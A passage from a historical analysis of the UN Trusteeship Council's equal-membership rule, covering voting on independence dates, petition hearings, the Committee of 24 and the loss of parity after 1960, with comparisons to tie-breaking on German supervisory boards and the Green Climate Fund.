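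The Assembly therefore asked the Council to investigate administrative unions. The Council's work on the subject led in 1950 to its Standing Committee on Administrative Unions, so the critics had won regular scrutiny of the unions, but not a say before one was formed, when it would have mattered most.

### Dates for independence

On 15 November 1949, the plenary considered a paragraph that called on the administering states to tell the Council what measures they intended to take towards self-government. The Belgian delegate, De Bruyne, objected that the Council would then consider itself qualified to discuss their intentions and pronounce on them, according to the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1949). He was right about the consequence, and the paragraph's supporters wanted it. A state that only had to report what it had done could always describe progress,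 but if it also had to report what it meant to do, and by when, others could hold it to its answer.

In a later Fourth Committee debate on a joint draft about dates, the French delegate gave a list of past reforms that included no date. The reforms, made in France's trust territories since 1946, included representative assemblies with wide powers, a larger electorate and new regional councils. According to a United Nations record, he said that the inhabitants were learning political responsibility and that France had consistently reported all this to the Council.

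On 18 January 1952 the Assembly adopted resolution 558 (VI), which invited the administering states to include in their annual reports an estimate of how long each territory would need to reach self-government or independence. The resolution excluded Somaliland, which already had a date. The vote was 38 to 8, with 11 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Attainment by the Trust Territories of the objective of self-government* (1952). The voting record shows how each state voted.

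| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administering members of the Council | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Soviet Union and its allies | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America | 15 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Arab states | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other states in Asia and Africa | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other Europe, Canada, Israel and Turkey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The United States was the only administering member to abstain. The three other opponents were Canada, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The resolution would still have passed if all eleven abstaining states had voted against it, since its 38 votes in favour would have been exactly two-thirds of the 57 cast.

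The resolution won 83 percent of the votes cast in the Assembly, but the Trusteeship Council would have tied 5–5 if its members had voted the same way there. Of the Council's twelve members as of February 1951, five had opposed the resolution (Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), five had supported it (Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Iraq, the Soviet Union and Thailand), and two had abstained (China and the United States).

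The Assembly repeated its request in further resolutions over the next few years. On 26 February 1957 it passed resolution 1064 (XI) by 45 votes to 14, with 16 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Attainment of self-government or independence by Trust Territories* (1957). The UN had grown from sixty members to eighty, but this majority was less secure than the one in 1952. If nine of the sixteen abstaining states had voted no, the resolution would have failed. Austria, one of the European states admitted in December 1955, abstained.

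The resolutions were not binding on administering states, but the repeated requests changed what the Council wrote about. According to the United Nations study of Article 76, the Council's 1956 report to the Assembly contained conclusions on each territory's progress towards self-government. It also covered whether the territories were raising adequate public revenue, which the Assembly had named as relevant to readiness. The same pressure led the Council to recommend "intermediate targets and dates" that year.

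### Allies with different aims

The 1952 majority did not depend on the Soviet Union and its allies. Without their five votes, the count would have been 33 to 8, still well over two-thirds. But if the fifteen Latin American supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been a 23 to 23 tie. The states that could decide such votes were mostly not communist, and they had their own reasons for taking up the subject.

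The critics already disagreed in 1946 over which states were "directly concerned". The Soviet Union claimed a voice in every trusteeship agreement because it was a great power, while India claimed a voice only in the agreement for Tanganyika. Several Arab delegations claimed a voice in any future agreement on an Arab country or a territory with Arab inhabitants.

John Foster Dulles of the United States produced a formula that let the Assembly approve the agreements without settling anyone's claim. Britain also removed from its West African drafts the statement that they complied with Article 79. India then withdrew its objection over Tanganyika but kept its claim on record, while the Soviet Union did not change its position. India still voted against all eight agreements in the Fourth Committee, as did Chile and the Soviet group. Chile changed its vote in the plenary so that the Council could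 be created. India later used the system and urged the colonial powers to place more territories under it.

The Philippines, independent only since July 1946, proposed a conference of the non-self-governing peoples themselves, not the governments that ruled them. This addressed the inhabitants' lack of a seat more directly than anything in the Soviet program, which gave the main role to states that spoke for the inhabitants.

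Soviet theorists wrote openly about the limits of Moscow's support. Dallin quotes a Soviet monograph of 1951 that described trusteeship as "an insignificant concession on the part of the colonial powers". According to the book, the Soviet Union would back the system as long as it helped the struggle for freedom, but stood for the revolutionary solution. For a time, Soviet doctrine treated non-communist nationalists as traitors to that struggle. The Soviet Union opposed a settlement of Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands whose terms Indonesia's own leaders accepted.

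Grantley Adams, a lawyer and labor leader from Barbados who spoke for Britain in the Fourth Committee in 1948, tried to discredit the whole campaign by saying that the Soviet group had no real concern for colonial peoples and wanted them as pawns in power politics. The charge had some force against Moscow, but little against the other states in the majority. Many governments evidently judged a Polish draft calling for faster progress in the territories separately from its sponsor. The draft passed the committee at that session by 26 votes to 10, with 10 abstentions, and the plenary adopted the resolution on the subject without objection.

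By the mid-1950s Moscow had become much friendlier to the new states of Asia and Africa, and Soviet commentators wrote with satisfaction that the West could no longer run the UN as it liked. Dallin thought they overestimated how automatically these states would side with Moscow.

### Seven requests that ended in ties

Assembly requests for Council action needed a majority in the Council, like any other proposal. According to the United Nations study of Article 89, seven proposals to carry out such requests failed on two successive tied votes in 1955 and 1956, one in seven of all the proposals lost in this way. The study does not describe the seven. Early in 1956 the Council tied 7–7 on a draft inviting administering states to report on when their territories would be ready. This looks like one of the seven, because it followed from the Assembly's resolutions on dates.

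The administering members could therefore block requests in the Council that they had failed to stop in the Assembly. The Assembly could then ask again the next year or bypass the Council, but it could not order a recount or cast the deciding vote in the Council. The Council could also leave a request without effect without voting it down, as it did with resolution 853 (IX).

The Assembly's requests fared better when the governing state wanted the same thing. In 1954 the Assembly asked the UN Secretary-General to consider, together with Italy, whether the World Bank should send a mission to study Somaliland's economy. Italy was in favor, but the Bank's president was reluctant because the Bank already had too much work. According to the United Nations study of Article 76, the Council then recommended that Italy make a formal request and said it hoped the Bank would reconsider, and a mission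 visited the territory from 9 March to 16 April 1956. Italy had good reason to want the Bank involved, because it expected an independent Somalia to need four to five million dollars a year in outside help for some time after 1960.

### Petitioners at the Fourth Committee

Article 87 gave the Assembly the same supervisory powers as the Council, but the Assembly left nearly all of this work to the Council. According to the United Nations study of the article, the Assembly used these powers directly only when its Fourth Committee heard petitioners in person. This exception was valuable to the critics because the committee could grant a hearing by a simple majority, which they had, while a tied vote in the Council could defeat a request.

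Several times, the Assembly heard people from trust territories before the Council could consider their cases. Scartozzi cites five Assembly resolutions from its 1952 to 1954 sessions in connection with this practice. The Assembly also repeatedly pressed the Council to deal with petitions faster and to set up a committee for them.

According to a United Nations record, the French delegate, Pignon, said that France favored oral hearings in principle, since the Charter gave the right of petition for the inhabitants' benefit. But he said that the Fourth Committee was "an organ of appeal" and that the Trusteeship Council and its committees should examine a petition first. This was a reasonable view of how a two-level system should work, but it would also have sent each petitioner first to the body where the administering states held half the votes.

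Israel later proposed a sub-committee to decide whether the Fourth Committee needed its own procedures for accepting and examining petitions. According to a United Nations record, Chamandi of Yemen replied that petitioners could explain their complaints properly only if the committee heard them directly, and that a sub-committee would make hearings harder to obtain. Both countries were non-administering states, but they disagreed over whether easier access or more orderly procedures would serve petitioners better.

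At its session in early 1960, the Trusteeship Council had 393 petitions on its agenda that asked for specific action. It adopted resolutions on only three and dropped another 95 because the French Cameroons had just become independent. It did not examine the remaining 295 because the administering states had sent no special representatives for the territories concerned, according to the United Nations study of Article 87.

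The Council did much better at its next session, adopting resolutions on 448 petitions. But a year later, when India suggested abolishing the Standing Committee on Petitions, the Soviet delegate said the committee's examinations were a mere formality and often ended with the Council referring the petitioner to the governing state's own reply. In 1962 the Council sent all its petitions on Ruanda-Urundi to the Fourth Committee.

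Portugal's refusal to report on its colonies gave the critics a chance to extend hearings beyond the trust territories. Portugal, which had joined the UN in 1955, insisted that the colonies were Portuguese provinces. In 1961 Senegal proposed that the Fourth Committee hear petitioners from the colonies, and the committee agreed by 78 votes to 5, with one abstention. The first to speak came from a liberation movement for Portuguese Guinea and Cape Verde.

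France, Portugal and the United Kingdom protested that the Charter provided for petitions only from trust territories. The Portuguese delegate predicted that the vote would set a precedent for every other colony. Scartozzi reports that Australia voted in favor, believing it would not set a precedent. Portugal's prediction was correct, and the committee still hears such petitioners today.

A hearing let petitioners state their case but gave them no remedy, and it favored people who could get to New York. Scartozzi notes that most inhabitants of today's remaining territories cannot afford the trip, so those who appear are not representative. Several petitioners at the 2016 session disclosed that member states had given them money. Travel was hardly easier for a villager from Ruanda-Urundi in the 1950s. The Council's visiting missions needed the governing state's consent, but they went to the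 people concerned.

### Walkouts, and the limits of a majority

Governments that could not outvote the critics sometimes boycotted the debate. In 1949 South Africa stayed away from the Fourth Committee's discussion of South-West Africa after the committee agreed to hear Michael Scott, an Anglican clergyman who spoke for the Herero people there. When the Assembly voted 28 to 27 in September 1955 to discuss Algeria, the French delegation walked out. It returned in November, after the Assembly dropped the subject. Neither dispute concerned a trust territory, but every administering state could see what the majority might take up next and what a boycott might achieve.

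An absence from the Council would have been self-defeating because it would have given the other side a majority, as the Soviet Union's absence had. But the administering states were so heavily outnumbered in the Assembly that they lost little by not voting, and their absence deprived the critics of the people they wanted to question.

Harold Jacobson explains in *Trusteeship* that the majority held back because the UN's work in the colonies depended on the voluntary cooperation of the governments that ran them. The anticolonial states could risk alienating a minor colonial power such as Belgium or Portugal, but not driving away the United Kingdom. A two-thirds majority was therefore most useful when it passed milder measures than it had the votes for. That changed after 1960, when the colonial powers themselves had accepted a much faster pace of decolonization.

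### Two committees for the other colonies

Most colonies were never under trusteeship. For these, Article 73(e) of the Charter required only that the administering states send the UN technical information on economic, social and educational conditions. The Assembly set up two bodies in turn to deal with these colonies, and only the first had equal numbers of administering and non-administering states.

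The General Assembly created a committee in 1947 that it later named the Committee on Information from Non-Self-Governing Territories. Eight members administered colonies: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Fourth Committee chose eight others, among them China, Egypt, India and the Soviet Union. Jacobson describes in *Trusteeship* how the committee imitated the Trusteeship Council, with a standard form modeled on the Council's questionnaire and recommendations parallel to the Council's.

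The committee had fewer powers, though. The Soviet Union wanted to make information on political conditions compulsory and to let the committee consider communications from outside governments. Other proposals would have let it send visiting missions. All of these failed. The committee's subject was still narrow in 1959. According to a United Nations document of that year, a report on progress in the territories was to cover each of them adequately but deal principally with problems common to all, using the information that governments had sent and supplementary material. A committee working on those lines could more easily discuss the shortage of teachers across the colonies than criticize one government for its schools.

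In return, it kept most of the governing states taking part. Some added specialists and inhabitants of the territories to their delegations, and many supplied political information that the Charter did not require. The exception was Belgium, which stopped taking part in 1953. It argued that if the UN supervised dependent peoples, it should also supervise those living inside independent states, not just those in overseas territories. Belgium was still required to send information on its colony, and the United Nations yearbook for 1960 lists the Belgian Congo among the territories on which reports were due that year.

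In December 1960 the enlarged Assembly adopted resolution 1514 (XV), which called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of trust territories and other colonies. No state voted against it, but nine abstained, including Australia, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain could not support the resolution's emphasis on instant independence for every territory, whatever its size. A year later the Assembly created a Special Committee to see that governments carried out the resolution.

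This time the General Assembly did not try to balance administering and non-administering states. Of the committee's seventeen original members, only Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States governed colonies. The committee soon grew to 24 members and became known as the Committee of 24.

| | Committee on Information | Special Committee on decolonization |
|---|---|---|
| Created | 1947 | 1961 |
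| Seats | Eight administering, eight elected | Anticolonial majority; 17 members, later 24 |
| Main task | Study information on conditions | Press for the transfer of power |
| Petitions | No power to accept them | Accepted them |
| Administering states that left | Belgium, 1953 | United Kingdom and United States, 1971 |

The critics gained a body that the governing states could not deadlock by voting together. Its procedures for hearing petitioners were much like the Council's, and Jacobson judges in *Trusteeship* that its powers were almost equal. In 1963 the Assembly decided to give it the work of the Committee on Information, which then dissolved.

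Cherniavsky (2018), in a paper for a UN seminar, describes a division of labor in which the Trusteeship Council continued to deal with the trust territories. In practice, the Special Committee examined some of them too, including Nauru and New Guinea in 1967, according to the United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples*. So a state that had tied a vote on Nauru in the Council could face the same question in the committee, where a tie was unlikely. That year's list also ranged from the Cocos Islands to Bermuda and the Falklands, and the committee did not have time to finish with all the territories on it.

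Working through the Assembly also meant somewhat less attention to what would follow colonial rule. Jacobson writes that the Trusteeship Council and the Committee on Information had worried more than the Assembly about the political systems of the emerging states, while the Assembly was content to call for plebiscites and universal suffrage. It is hard to say whether the equal seats caused the two older bodies' concern. Governments that ran a territory knew its institutions in detail, and they also had an interest in finding reasons for delay.

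The United Kingdom and the United States left the Special Committee in January 1971. The committee could still pass resolutions as easily as before, since the two had been in a small minority. But between them they governed many of the territories still on its list, and the committee now had to question them as non-members. Britain kept sending the UN yearly information under Article 73(e), the one duty the Charter had imposed on Britain from the start.

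## How independence for the territories ended equal membership

The Trusteeship Council could have equal numbers of administering and non-administering states only while enough states governed trust territories, yet its task was to help end their rule. Sydney Bailey saw in 1959 that keeping the numbers equal would become difficult the following year, when three territories were due to leave the system. In *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council*, Bailey wrote that the UN's founders did not seem to have foreseen this problem.

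### Leaving the Council and changing sides

An administering member that gave up its last trust territory normally left the Council. When Italy gave up Somaliland, the administering side lost one member and the non-administering side stayed the same size. France kept its seat because it was a permanent member of the Security Council. Once it governed no trust territory, it moved to the non-administering side, which changed the difference between the two sides by two votes.

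The General Assembly could not replace the administering states that the Council lost as territories became independent, because it could elect only non-administering states. If the administering side fell behind, the Assembly could restore the balance only by leaving seats empty when elected members' terms ended, which worked as long as the Council still had elected members. In 1968 the Council fell below James Murray's minimum of three administering states, two of them permanent members.

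| From | What changed | Administering | Non-administering | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1960 | Bolivia replaced Haiti | Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | China, Soviet Union, Bolivia, Burma, India, Paraguay, United Arab Republic | 7–7 |
| 28 April 1960 | French Togoland independent; France changed sides | Australia, Belgium, Italy, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | The same seven and France | 6–8 |
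| 1 July 1960 | Somaliland independent; Italy left | Australia, Belgium, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | The same eight | 5–8 |
| January 1962 | Three elected terms over | The same five | China, France, Soviet Union, Bolivia, India | 5–5 |
| July 1962 | Ruanda-Urundi independent; Belgium left | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | The same five | 4–5 |
| 1966 to January 1968 | One elected seat | The same four | China, France, Soviet Union, Liberia | 4–4 |
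| 1 February 1968 | Nauru independent; New Zealand left and Britain changed sides | Australia, United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, Liberia | 2–5 |
| January 1969 | Liberia's term over | Australia, United States | China, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | 2–4 |
| September 1975 | Papua New Guinea independent; Australia left | United States | The same four | 1–4 |

The UN Secretary-General gave several of these counts in a November 1967 note, which is part of the *Special Report of the Trusteeship Council* (1967).

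The French Cameroons became independent on 1 January 1960, but France remained an administering member because it still governed French Togoland. That trusteeship ended on 27 April, during a Council session under an Italian president, Girolamo Vitelli. The session closed on 30 June, and Italy ceased to be a member the next day, according to the United Nations index to the Council's proceedings.

Two elected members would then have been enough to balance the Council, but it had five. The record of the UN Trusteeship Council's *1176th (closing) meeting* (1961) shows thirteen delegations still present in July 1961. The surplus disappeared that December, when the terms of Burma, Paraguay and the United Arab Republic ended and nobody took their places. Belgium's departure in July 1962 upset the balance again until the terms of Bolivia and India ended that December. From then on, the formula required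 only one elected member.

### The sleeping partners in Nauru

Tanganyika became independent at the end of 1961 and Western Samoa at the start of 1962. After that, Britain and New Zealand counted as administering members only because they shared the trusteeship over Nauru with Australia, which governed the island on behalf of all three.

India's delegate had raised this problem in the General Assembly in December 1959, arguing that Australia, not New Zealand, was answerable to the Council for Nauru. He called New Zealand "the sleeping partner" in the agreement. Charmian Toussaint had made a similar point in a 1956 book on the trusteeship system. Article 81 of the Charter defines the administering authority as the authority that "will exercise the administration" of the territory, and only Australia did so in Nauru. Bailey took the opposite view, while noting that Article 86 gives seats to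 "Members administering trust territories", not to "administering authorities".

In November 1967, the British delegate told the Council that Britain had never taken part in Nauru's day-to-day administration, according to the record of the UN Trusteeship Council's *1323rd meeting* (1967). His statement came close to conceding the facts India had cited.

But Britain and New Zealand had a material stake in Nauru. Together with Australia, they had bought the rights to the island's phosphate in 1919 and appointed the commissioners who mined it. Head Chief Hammer De Roburt of Nauru, who spoke as a special adviser to the Australian delegation, said the Nauruans held all three governments responsible for restoring land mined before July 1967. The wording of the Charter favors India's argument, but if equal numbers were meant to balance the states under supervision against outsiders, Britain and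 New Zealand's stake in the island was a good reason to count them with Australia.

If only Australia had counted as administering Nauru, the Council after July 1962 would have had two administering states, Australia and the United States, and four non-administering ones, the other permanent members of the Security Council. New Zealand would have had no seat, and the Assembly would have had no reason to elect Liberia, because the non-administering states would already have been in the majority. Angie Brooks of Liberia, the Council's president when it dealt with Nauru's independence, therefore owed her place there to the practice of also counting New Zealand and the United Kingdom as administering states. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* notes that, on India's reading, the Council had been unbalanced for six years without anyone noticing.

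### Whether an unequal Council was lawful

The General Assembly debated the legal position on 12 December 1959, before the first imbalance, and again on 7 April 1961, when the Council had five administering and eight non-administering members. In 1959, Husain of Pakistan said that without parity "it is not a Trusteeship Council, but something else". In 1961, Mongi Slim of Tunisia warned that the Council was in an illegal position that could impair the validity of its decisions. If they were right, everything the Council had adopted since 28 April 1960 was open to doubt. Neither had an obvious interest in making this argument, since the imbalance on paper favored the critics of colonial rule. The Council met three days after Slim's warning with the same thirteen members.

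Both men could cite the last clause of Article 86, under which the Assembly elects as many members as necessary "to ensure" that the total is equally divided. That wording seems to make equal division a requirement for the Council.

Toussaint read the clause more narrowly. Article 86 seats the administering states and the remaining permanent members without mentioning balance. Equality comes up only in the part about elections, so in Toussaint's view it matters only when the Assembly is deciding whether to elect someone. Toussaint concluded that the clause "comes into operation only when the administering Powers are in the majority". This fits the way elections work, because electing more non-administering members can correct an administering majority but not a non-administering one. A weakness of this reading is that the drafters wrote "equally divided" when they could have written that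 administering states should have no more than half the seats.

Theodor Meron argued that the UN had never, in practice, treated a temporary imbalance as illegal. His argument suited the years 1960 to 1962, when everyone could see which terms would expire and when. It applied less well in 1968, because no election or expiring term could make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal again.

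The consequences of the strict reading also got worse with time. In 1960 it implied that the Assembly should shorten some elected terms. After Nauru's independence it implied that no lawful Council could exist, although New Guinea and the Pacific Islands were still under trusteeship and their inhabitants still needed somewhere to send petitions. Under the principle of effectiveness, international lawyers often prefer a reading that allows a treaty to work. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* cites Hersch Lauterpacht's 1949 essay on this principle, and a 1950 opinion in which the International Court of Justice said that its duty was to interpret treaties, not to revise them. Toussaint's interpretation avoids the objection that it revises the treaty, since it preserves the Council without adding to the text.

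### The Secretary-General's answer

On 22 November 1967 the Council unanimously recommended ending the trusteeship over Nauru on the island's independence day, 31 January 1968. New Zealand's delegate, Craw, said his country would then presumably lose its seat, which would be "a moment of some nostalgia". A New Zealand prime minister had chaired the committee that drafted the trusteeship provisions in 1945. Brooks then asked the Secretary-General for a legal study of the Council's future membership, and the Secretariat had it ready for the next morning's meeting.

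The Secretary-General adopted Toussaint's interpretation in substance. He wrote that the clause on elections was a remedy for an excess of administering states and would become inoperative, since such an excess was unlikely to recur. The clause was meant to secure adequate outside supervision for the sake of the inhabitants, and a permanent majority of non-administering states could provide that equally well. He added that the Charter had never required equal numbers in the Fourth Committee or the Assembly, and he listed the three earlier periods when the Council had worked with a non-administering majority.

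This was a sensible way to keep the Council going, but it gave a one-sided account of why the rule existed. The rule had also protected the administering states, and the Secretary-General addressed that in a single sentence, saying that they could raise the matter through appropriate procedures if they thought the loss of parity would harm them.

None of them did so when the Council discussed the study on 23 November. Only the Soviet delegate, Shakhov, commented, according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Thirteen Hundred and Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). Since he saw the rule only as a guard against an administering majority, he concluded that the Council could lawfully continue without New Zealand. Liberia had to stay until its term expired. He saw no need to amend the Charter. The Council took note of the study and of his remarks in a meeting that lasted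 about half an hour.

Eight years earlier, another Soviet delegate had wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on 27 April 1960, the day French administration of Togoland ended. Otherwise, he said, the Council would be working with a membership contrary to the Charter, "and that cannot be permitted". *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* remarks drily that the Soviets must have changed their position after reconsidering the legal merits, since an oversight was out of the question.

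Soviet interests are a simpler explanation. In 1960 the Assembly could have restored equality without affecting the Soviet seat. By 1968 only a Charter amendment might have restored it, and the Secretary-General pointed out that no amendment could make the two sides equal while all five permanent members kept their seats. The Soviet Union had insisted on a guaranteed seat in 1945 and generally opposed amending the Charter, so it had little reason to reopen Article 86.

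### Five possible remedies

The Assembly could have ended some elected terms early. When France became a non-administering member in April 1960, the Council needed three elected members instead of five, so two would have had to leave. The Philippines and Yugoslavia had set a partial precedent in 1955, when they settled their deadlock over a Security Council seat by splitting the two-year term. Bailey, apparently referring to that deal, noted that the parties had accepted it before the election. The three states elected to the Trusteeship Council in October 1958 had made no such agreement. In December 1959, on the same day as the debate about parity, the Assembly prolonged the coming surplus by electing Bolivia and India for full three-year terms.

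Bailey also suggested asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on what Article 86 required. He doubted that governments would wait for one, because some might want to force a decision on the dispute first. An opinion would have been most useful in 1960, when the Assembly could still have adjusted the numbers to comply.

Amending the Charter was harder, since all five permanent members had to ratify any change. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* argues that their initial opposition need not have blocked an amendment. In 1963 only one of the five, China, voted in the Assembly to enlarge the Security Council, and none voted to enlarge the Economic and Social Council. Both amendments still came into force, and the article attributes this kind of success to the moral pressure of an Assembly vote. A separate obstacle was that there were two administering states,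 Australia and the United States, and four other permanent members, so the drafters of an amendment would have had to remove two of those four or give up equal membership. They could have given Australia and the United States two votes each, which would have made the votes equal but not the number of members. The Secretary-General's note did not discuss that possibility.

Shakhov preferred to leave the remaining colonial questions to the Committee of 24 and the Assembly. The Secretary-General's note contained a practical objection to bypassing the Trusteeship Council. The administering states had promised in the trusteeship agreements to cooperate with the Council, but they had not expressly promised to cooperate with any other body the Assembly might choose.

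The UN chose to tolerate the imbalance. Liberia served until 31 December 1968, the Assembly elected no successor, and from then on every member sat by right. In 1969 it was still unsettled whether years of such practice could change the meaning of Article 86. That spring, the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties dropped a draft article allowing states to modify a treaty through their later practice, but kept a rule that such practice can help to interpret one. The UN could therefore defend an unequal Council more easily as an application of Toussaint's reading than as an unwritten amendment.

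### The Council after equality

The loss of equal numbers in 1960 did not at first change how the Council organized its work. Between 4 May and 27 June, when non-administering states held eight of its fourteen seats, the Council appointed five drafting committees and gave each side two places on every one. On 10 May it replaced France with the United States on a committee on rural development, whose other members were China, India and the United Kingdom. Without the change, three of the four members would have been non-administering states. The non-administering states could have used their majority to take more places, but that majority may have been unreliable, since France had ceased to be an administering member only a few weeks earlier and was unlikely to side against other colonial powers.

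Shakhov still saw the Council as a colonial body in 1967. After it rejected his proposal that members of the Committee of 24 join its mission to Nauru and New Guinea, he blamed "the colonialist majority". The administering states then had only four of the eight votes, so he must have been counting at least one non-administering state as their ally.

After 1968, the votes on the Pacific Islands confirmed that the labels "administering" and "non-administering" now meant little. The figures come from two United Nations studies of Article 83, one covering roughly 1969 to 1978 and the other a supplement on the Council's last years.

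| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Adopt a visiting mission's report | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1973 | Take note of the next mission's views | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1975 | Send observers to a plebiscite in the Marianas | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1976 | Stop reporting to the General Assembly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1976 | Take note of the observers' report | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1976 | Take note of a visiting mission's report | 2 | 0 | 2 |
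| 1978 | Send observers to a constitutional referendum | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| March 1989 | Send a mission to Palau | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| June 1989 | Take note of that mission's report | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| January 1990 | Send observers to a plebiscite in Palau | 4 | 1 | 0 |

None of these votes was tied. The United States could not have blocked anything alone, but it did not need to, because Britain and France usually supported it and the Soviet Union was usually isolated. China had a seat but apparently did not vote between the early 1970s and March 1989. When the Council debated the Palau mission that month, only Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States spoke for their governments, according to the United Nations index.

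In 1976, two of the resolutions passed with only two votes in favor, probably those of France and Britain. Padilla Nervo of Mexico had warned in 1947 that abstentions could lead to this.

The decision to stop reporting to the Assembly weakened the critics most. After New Guinea left the system, only the strategic area remained. The United States argued that under Article 83 the Council now had to report only to the Security Council. Britain added that earlier information to the Assembly about the islands had been a courtesy. The Soviet delegate answered that the Council had always made two reports, and that it could not drop one by itself because it was subordinate to both the Assembly and the Security Council. The text supported the American position more clearly. But the decision also removed the main way that states outvoted in the Council had appealed to a larger body. The Security Council,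 where the United States had a veto, took no specific action on the reports it received.

Visiting missions changed too. They had normally drawn two members from each side, but the mission planned for 1973 had one member from an administering state, Australia, and three from the non-administering states France, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. The Council had never invited the Soviet Union to name a member before. The Soviet appointee disagreed with parts of the report, which had to attribute some of its conclusions to the other three members. From 1975 the Council opened its periodic missions to any member that wished to join except the United States, which would provide only an escort officer. This exclusion was stricter than anything the critics had obtained in the 1950s. Under the new rule, the 1976 mission had only two members, one French and one British.

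The same two countries, Britain and France, made up the drafting committee on the islands until 1992, when China and Russia joined it. Both were formally non-administering states, writing recommendations to the only administering one, the United States. But both had run trust territories themselves, and they defended the American position on most of the disputed points.

The Council also did less with petitions. According to a United Nations study of Article 87, it had abolished its Standing Committee on Petitions in 1962 because so few were arriving. In the years up to 1978, it examined 53 written petitions about the islands and heard 50 people in person, but adopted no resolution on the substance of any petition. Instead, it took note of the petitions as a group and referred petitioners to the American replies.

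In 1974 a member of the Congress of Micronesia told the Council that the American High Commissioner could veto local laws, and that if the Congress insisted, the final decision lay with the US Secretary of the Interior. When the Soviet delegate asked what help the Micronesians wanted, they asked the Council to make recommendations to the United States on the veto and the territory's budget. The High Commissioner replied that bills had passed over his veto only three times in five years, and that one of them had become law. France suggested that the Council hear in future what the United States had done about such requests.

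It is hard to say how much of this followed from the loss of equal numbers. The Council was down to one territory, which was under the Security Council's authority, and its membership had shrunk to five great powers. The last elected members from Asia and Africa had left in 1968 under the formula meant to balance the Council. The Soviet Union's main complaint was that the United States was breaking up the territory by negotiating separately with its districts. Elected members from Asia and Africa might have pressed that complaint harder, or they might have accepted the answer that the districts themselves had chosen to separate.

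Soviet opposition faded at the end of the Cold War. In June 1990 the Council took note of a report on Palau without a vote. In May 1994 it declared that the United States had "satisfactorily discharged its obligations" there. When Palau became independent that October, the United States joined the other four permanent members on the non-administering side.

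## How other equally divided boards settle ties

The Trusteeship Council gave its two groups equal seats and rejected any proposal that tied twice, so its record alone is not enough to tell whether the equal seats or the tie rule produced a given result. Other boards also have two equal groups but handle ties differently. On the supervisory boards of large German companies, one person can break a tie. The Green Climate Fund worked by consensus for years, then added a vote as a last resort. The US Federal Election Commission needs four votes out of six, so neither party can act alone.

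### German companies

Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Under a 1976 law, employees fill half the supervisory board's seats in companies with more than 2,000 workers, and shareholders choose the other half. Each side has six, eight or ten members, depending on company size. Trade unions hold two or three of the employee seats, according to an English text of the law from Deutsche Flagge, a German shipping administration website. Another employee seat goes to a senior manager, whose interests may be closer to the shareholders'.

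The board elects its chair by a two-thirds majority. If no candidate gets that many votes, the shareholders' representatives choose the chair and the employees' representatives choose the deputy. After a tie the board votes again, as the Trusteeship Council did. If the second ballot is also tied, the chair has two votes, so on a board of twenty the shareholders can win by 11 to 10. The deputy never has a second vote. When the board appoints managers, it must also try mediation before the chair can use the second vote.

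The second vote helps the shareholders only if they are united. If one of their ten members votes with the employees, the employees win 11 to 9 and there is no tie to break. Still, only the shareholders can always win by voting together. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1979 partly because the shareholders kept the final say over a company they owned.

An older law, passed in 1951, covers coal and steel companies. The two sides again have equal numbers, usually five each, but the board also has a neutral member as chair, according to IG Metall, Germany's metalworkers' union. The other board members propose this tie-breaker, and at least three members from each side must support the proposal before the shareholders' meeting votes on it. If they cannot agree on a name, a mediation committee suggests candidates.

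The *Co-Determination Law* (1951), published by German History in Documents and Images, also let national union organizations object to a nominee for an employee seat who seemed unlikely to work responsibly for the company and the wider economy. If the works councils, which represent a company's staff, rejected the objection, the federal minister of labor could make the final decision. No outside authority had comparable power over the delegates governments sent to the Trusteeship Council.

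Supervisory boards meet in private, so it is hard to count their ties or the times a chair has used the second vote. A count would also miss part of the second vote's effect, because employee members who know they will lose a tie may settle for less before anyone votes.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared stock corporations founded before and after a reform of August 1994. The reform exempted new corporations from giving workers a third of the board seats but kept the requirement for slightly older ones. Worker seats had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment. This is good evidence that the seats did not drive capital away, but workers with a third of the votes can always be outvoted, so the study does not measure the effect of equal numbers.

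*Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004), an earlier comparison by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid, bears more directly on equal representation. It found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31 percent stock market discount to those where employees had a third of the seats. Investors may have expected employees to win concessions even without the deciding vote. But the law requires equal representation only in larger companies, so it is hard to separate the effect of the extra seats from other effects of size.

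Labor's main criticism is of the tie rule itself. IG Metall wants to abolish the double vote because, in its experience, decisions too often no longer result from dialogue and the employee side loses. The union has an obvious interest in the change, but a side that can win alone does have less need to persuade the other. Abolishing the double vote without adding a neutral member could leave a divided board unable to appoint the people who run the company.

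### The Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects that help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its 24 board members are split equally between developed and developing countries. According to the Third World Network, an advocacy organization based in Malaysia, the fund's 2011 founding document required the board to make decisions by consensus and to work out a procedure for cases in which consensus proved impossible. The board took eight years to work out that procedure.

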